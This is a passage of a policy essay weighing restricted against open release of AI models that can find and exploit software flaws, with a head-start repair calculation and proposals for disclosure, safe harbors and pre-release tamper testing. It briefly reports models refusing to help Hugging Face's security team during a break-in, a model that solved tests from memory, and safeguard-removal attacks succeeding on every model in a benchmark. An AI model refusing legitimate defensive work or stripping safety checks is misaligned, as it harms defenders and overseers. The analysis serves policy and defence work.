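The weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider comparable at building exploits, came out around August 28, nearly five months after Anthropic's announcement. That fits the lag of four to seven months in hacking that AISI measured for earlier open-weight models. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the general lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG. A company that withholds a model today should probably expect a shorter head start than it would have had two years ago.

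The restriction delayed access by at most 143 days. Anthropic began selling a related model, Fable 5, to the public after 63 days, on June 9, and relied on its safeguards to prevent misuse. Anyone who could get past those safeguards had a shorter wait.

Some attackers may not have needed to wait for Mythos. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests. Aisle sells a competing product, so its claim needs checking. If the claim is true, the restriction kept less from attackers than Anthropic believed. The Glasswing partners could then also have found many of the 10,000 flaws without Mythos, so the project's benefit would be smaller too.

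### When a head start is useful

A list of vulnerabilities protects nobody until someone writes the patches and the owners of the affected systems install them. How much of this can happen in time depends on the length of the head start, T, and on how long it takes to get from finding a flaw to installing its patch, d. If defenders find flaws at a steady rate during the head start, then

share fixed in time = (T − d) / T

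as long as d is shorter than T. Otherwise the share is zero. The table uses invented repair times.

| Head start | 30 days to repair | 60 days to repair | 90 days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 days | 79% | 58% | 37% |
| 70 days | 57% | 14% | 0% |
| 14 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If repairs take 60 days, a 143-day head start would let defenders fix about 5,800 of 10,000 flaws. Halving the head start would reduce that to about 1,400. If repairs took 30 days, however, defenders could fix almost as many flaws with the shorter head start as they could with the longer one and 60-day repairs. If open-weight models keep catching up more quickly, defenders will gain more from speeding up repairs than from relying on longer secrecy.

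The calculation doesn't account for flaws that might never have interested an attacker, and fixing those gained little. It also leaves out the added risk to owners who don't install a patch, since each patch shows attackers where the flaw was, as happened with PHP.

Z.ai's two weeks would have been far too short to repair other people's software, but long enough to test and adjust the model's own refusals. With GPT-2 there was plenty of time, but no patch can stop people from believing a false article. No delay can protect already downloaded models against a weight-level attack, though it can give developers time to decide what to release next.

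Cryptography may need the longest delays, because so many systems depend on the same methods. Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026, that they had restricted access to the weaknesses they found (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*).

Lawfare, a publication on security and law, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, mainly by improving the security of government and private systems. This seems right in the long run, but it isn't really an argument against Glasswing, because the project's purpose was to make some of those improvements first.

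### What secrecy costs

Other researchers can't fully check a result without the prompts behind it. They may be unable to tell whether a high attack success rate comes from a weak model, unusually good prompts or a lenient judge. *ADVERSA* offers to share its prompts on request, which helps, but access depends on whether the author replies and who the author thinks deserves it.

GLM-5.3 was open to more outside scrutiny than Mythos Preview. Within about two months of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the US and Japanese governments and a competitor had published evaluations. The security company Irregular had discovered that the model often solved its tests from memory. During the restricted release of Mythos Preview, only people Anthropic had chosen could test it for similar problems.

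Restriction also gives an advantage to whoever decides on access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. The two companies therefore decide who counts as a defender. Large firms with security departments are easier to vet than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, even if the volunteer needs the help more. US models refused to help even the security team at Hugging Face, a well-known company, during a break-in.

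*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) concedes that restricting access concentrates power and that wide access might lead to countermeasures sooner, but still favors "structured access" for sensitive research. Trusted universities and government institutions would prove their identity, use the AI through a monitored connection, and lose access if they misused it. This would let in more people than Glasswing did, but researchers outside those institutions would still need someone to vouch for them.

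These drawbacks are harder to justify when a competitor publishes something similar. CFG gives an example from 2025. Anthropic kept Opus 4's weights private and warned that the model might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to check.

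### Rules and proposals

Academic conferences could set such a standard for research papers, but their current rules require little. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that includes a question about whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer that the question doesn't apply. The guidelines suggest usage restrictions or safety filters and call for a "best faith effort". The question mentions only data and models, so researchers releasing a method for removing safeguards from other people's models could arguably skip it. Adding methods and code to the question would be a small change that would at least make authors explain what they expect attackers to gain.

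*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes much further, proposing that high-risk organizations and researchers submit their results to an official authority before publishing them, with automated classifiers to speed up the review. This is part of a plan to enforce international limits on research that makes AI more capable. Requiring the same review for safety research would be a mistake unless the reviewers were fast and independent of the AI companies. A slow review would delay warnings about flaws, and a company that influenced the reviewers could suppress warnings that embarrassed it.

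People who look for flaws also need to know they won't be punished for it. A safe harbor is a promise not to ban or sue testers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting what they find and not harming other users. AISI's exempt accounts gave it part of this protection. An independent researcher who ran the same experiment would probably lose their account and might face legal threats for breaking the terms of service, so a safe harbor would help outsiders most. Criminals could claim to be testing in good faith, as ARTEX's users did, so companies would have to require registration or an early report, which criminals would rather avoid.

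A shared reporting channel would solve the problem the cipher researchers had. One report could reach every developer whose models have the same flaw, and a common publication deadline would keep one slow company from making the other companies' users wait indefinitely. MLCommons has contributed advice on responsible disclosure for an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8.

For hosted models, Wybitul proposes restricting individual answers instead of whole models. The provider would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and give each answer only to users with the right credentials. An identity check, which costs less than $2 per person, would be enough for moderately risky material. A question about the surface proteins of viruses might require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that even a crude version that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect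 only 0.85 percent of queries. The drawbacks are that the provider would know who asked what, and that scientists in countries without recognized certificates could lose access.

None of this works once the weights are public, so proposals for open-weight models focus on the decision to release them. CFG wants developers to open models in tiers, with more openness for models they have shown to be safe. It would like formal international standards but considers the process of setting them too slow, so it suggests that government AI institutes define the tests and thresholds in the meantime.

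Adam Hadley, of Tech Against Terrorism, says that before releasing a powerful model's weights, its developer should try to remove the safeguards and publish the results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks the developer should restrict or cancel the release. In July 2026, he knew of no major open-weight release that had come with such a test. He also wants companies that run open-weight models for others to check customers who make large-scale use of models whose safeguards have been removed.

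A company that can train a model like GLM-5.3 could easily afford the test, since Anthropic spent about $4,400 on removing GLM-5.3's refusals. But the developer can nearly always predict the result, because at least one attack worked on every model in *TamperBench*. It would learn more by measuring what the model can do once its refusals are gone. It should do this before announcing a release date, and should decide in advance which result would lead it to keep the weights private.
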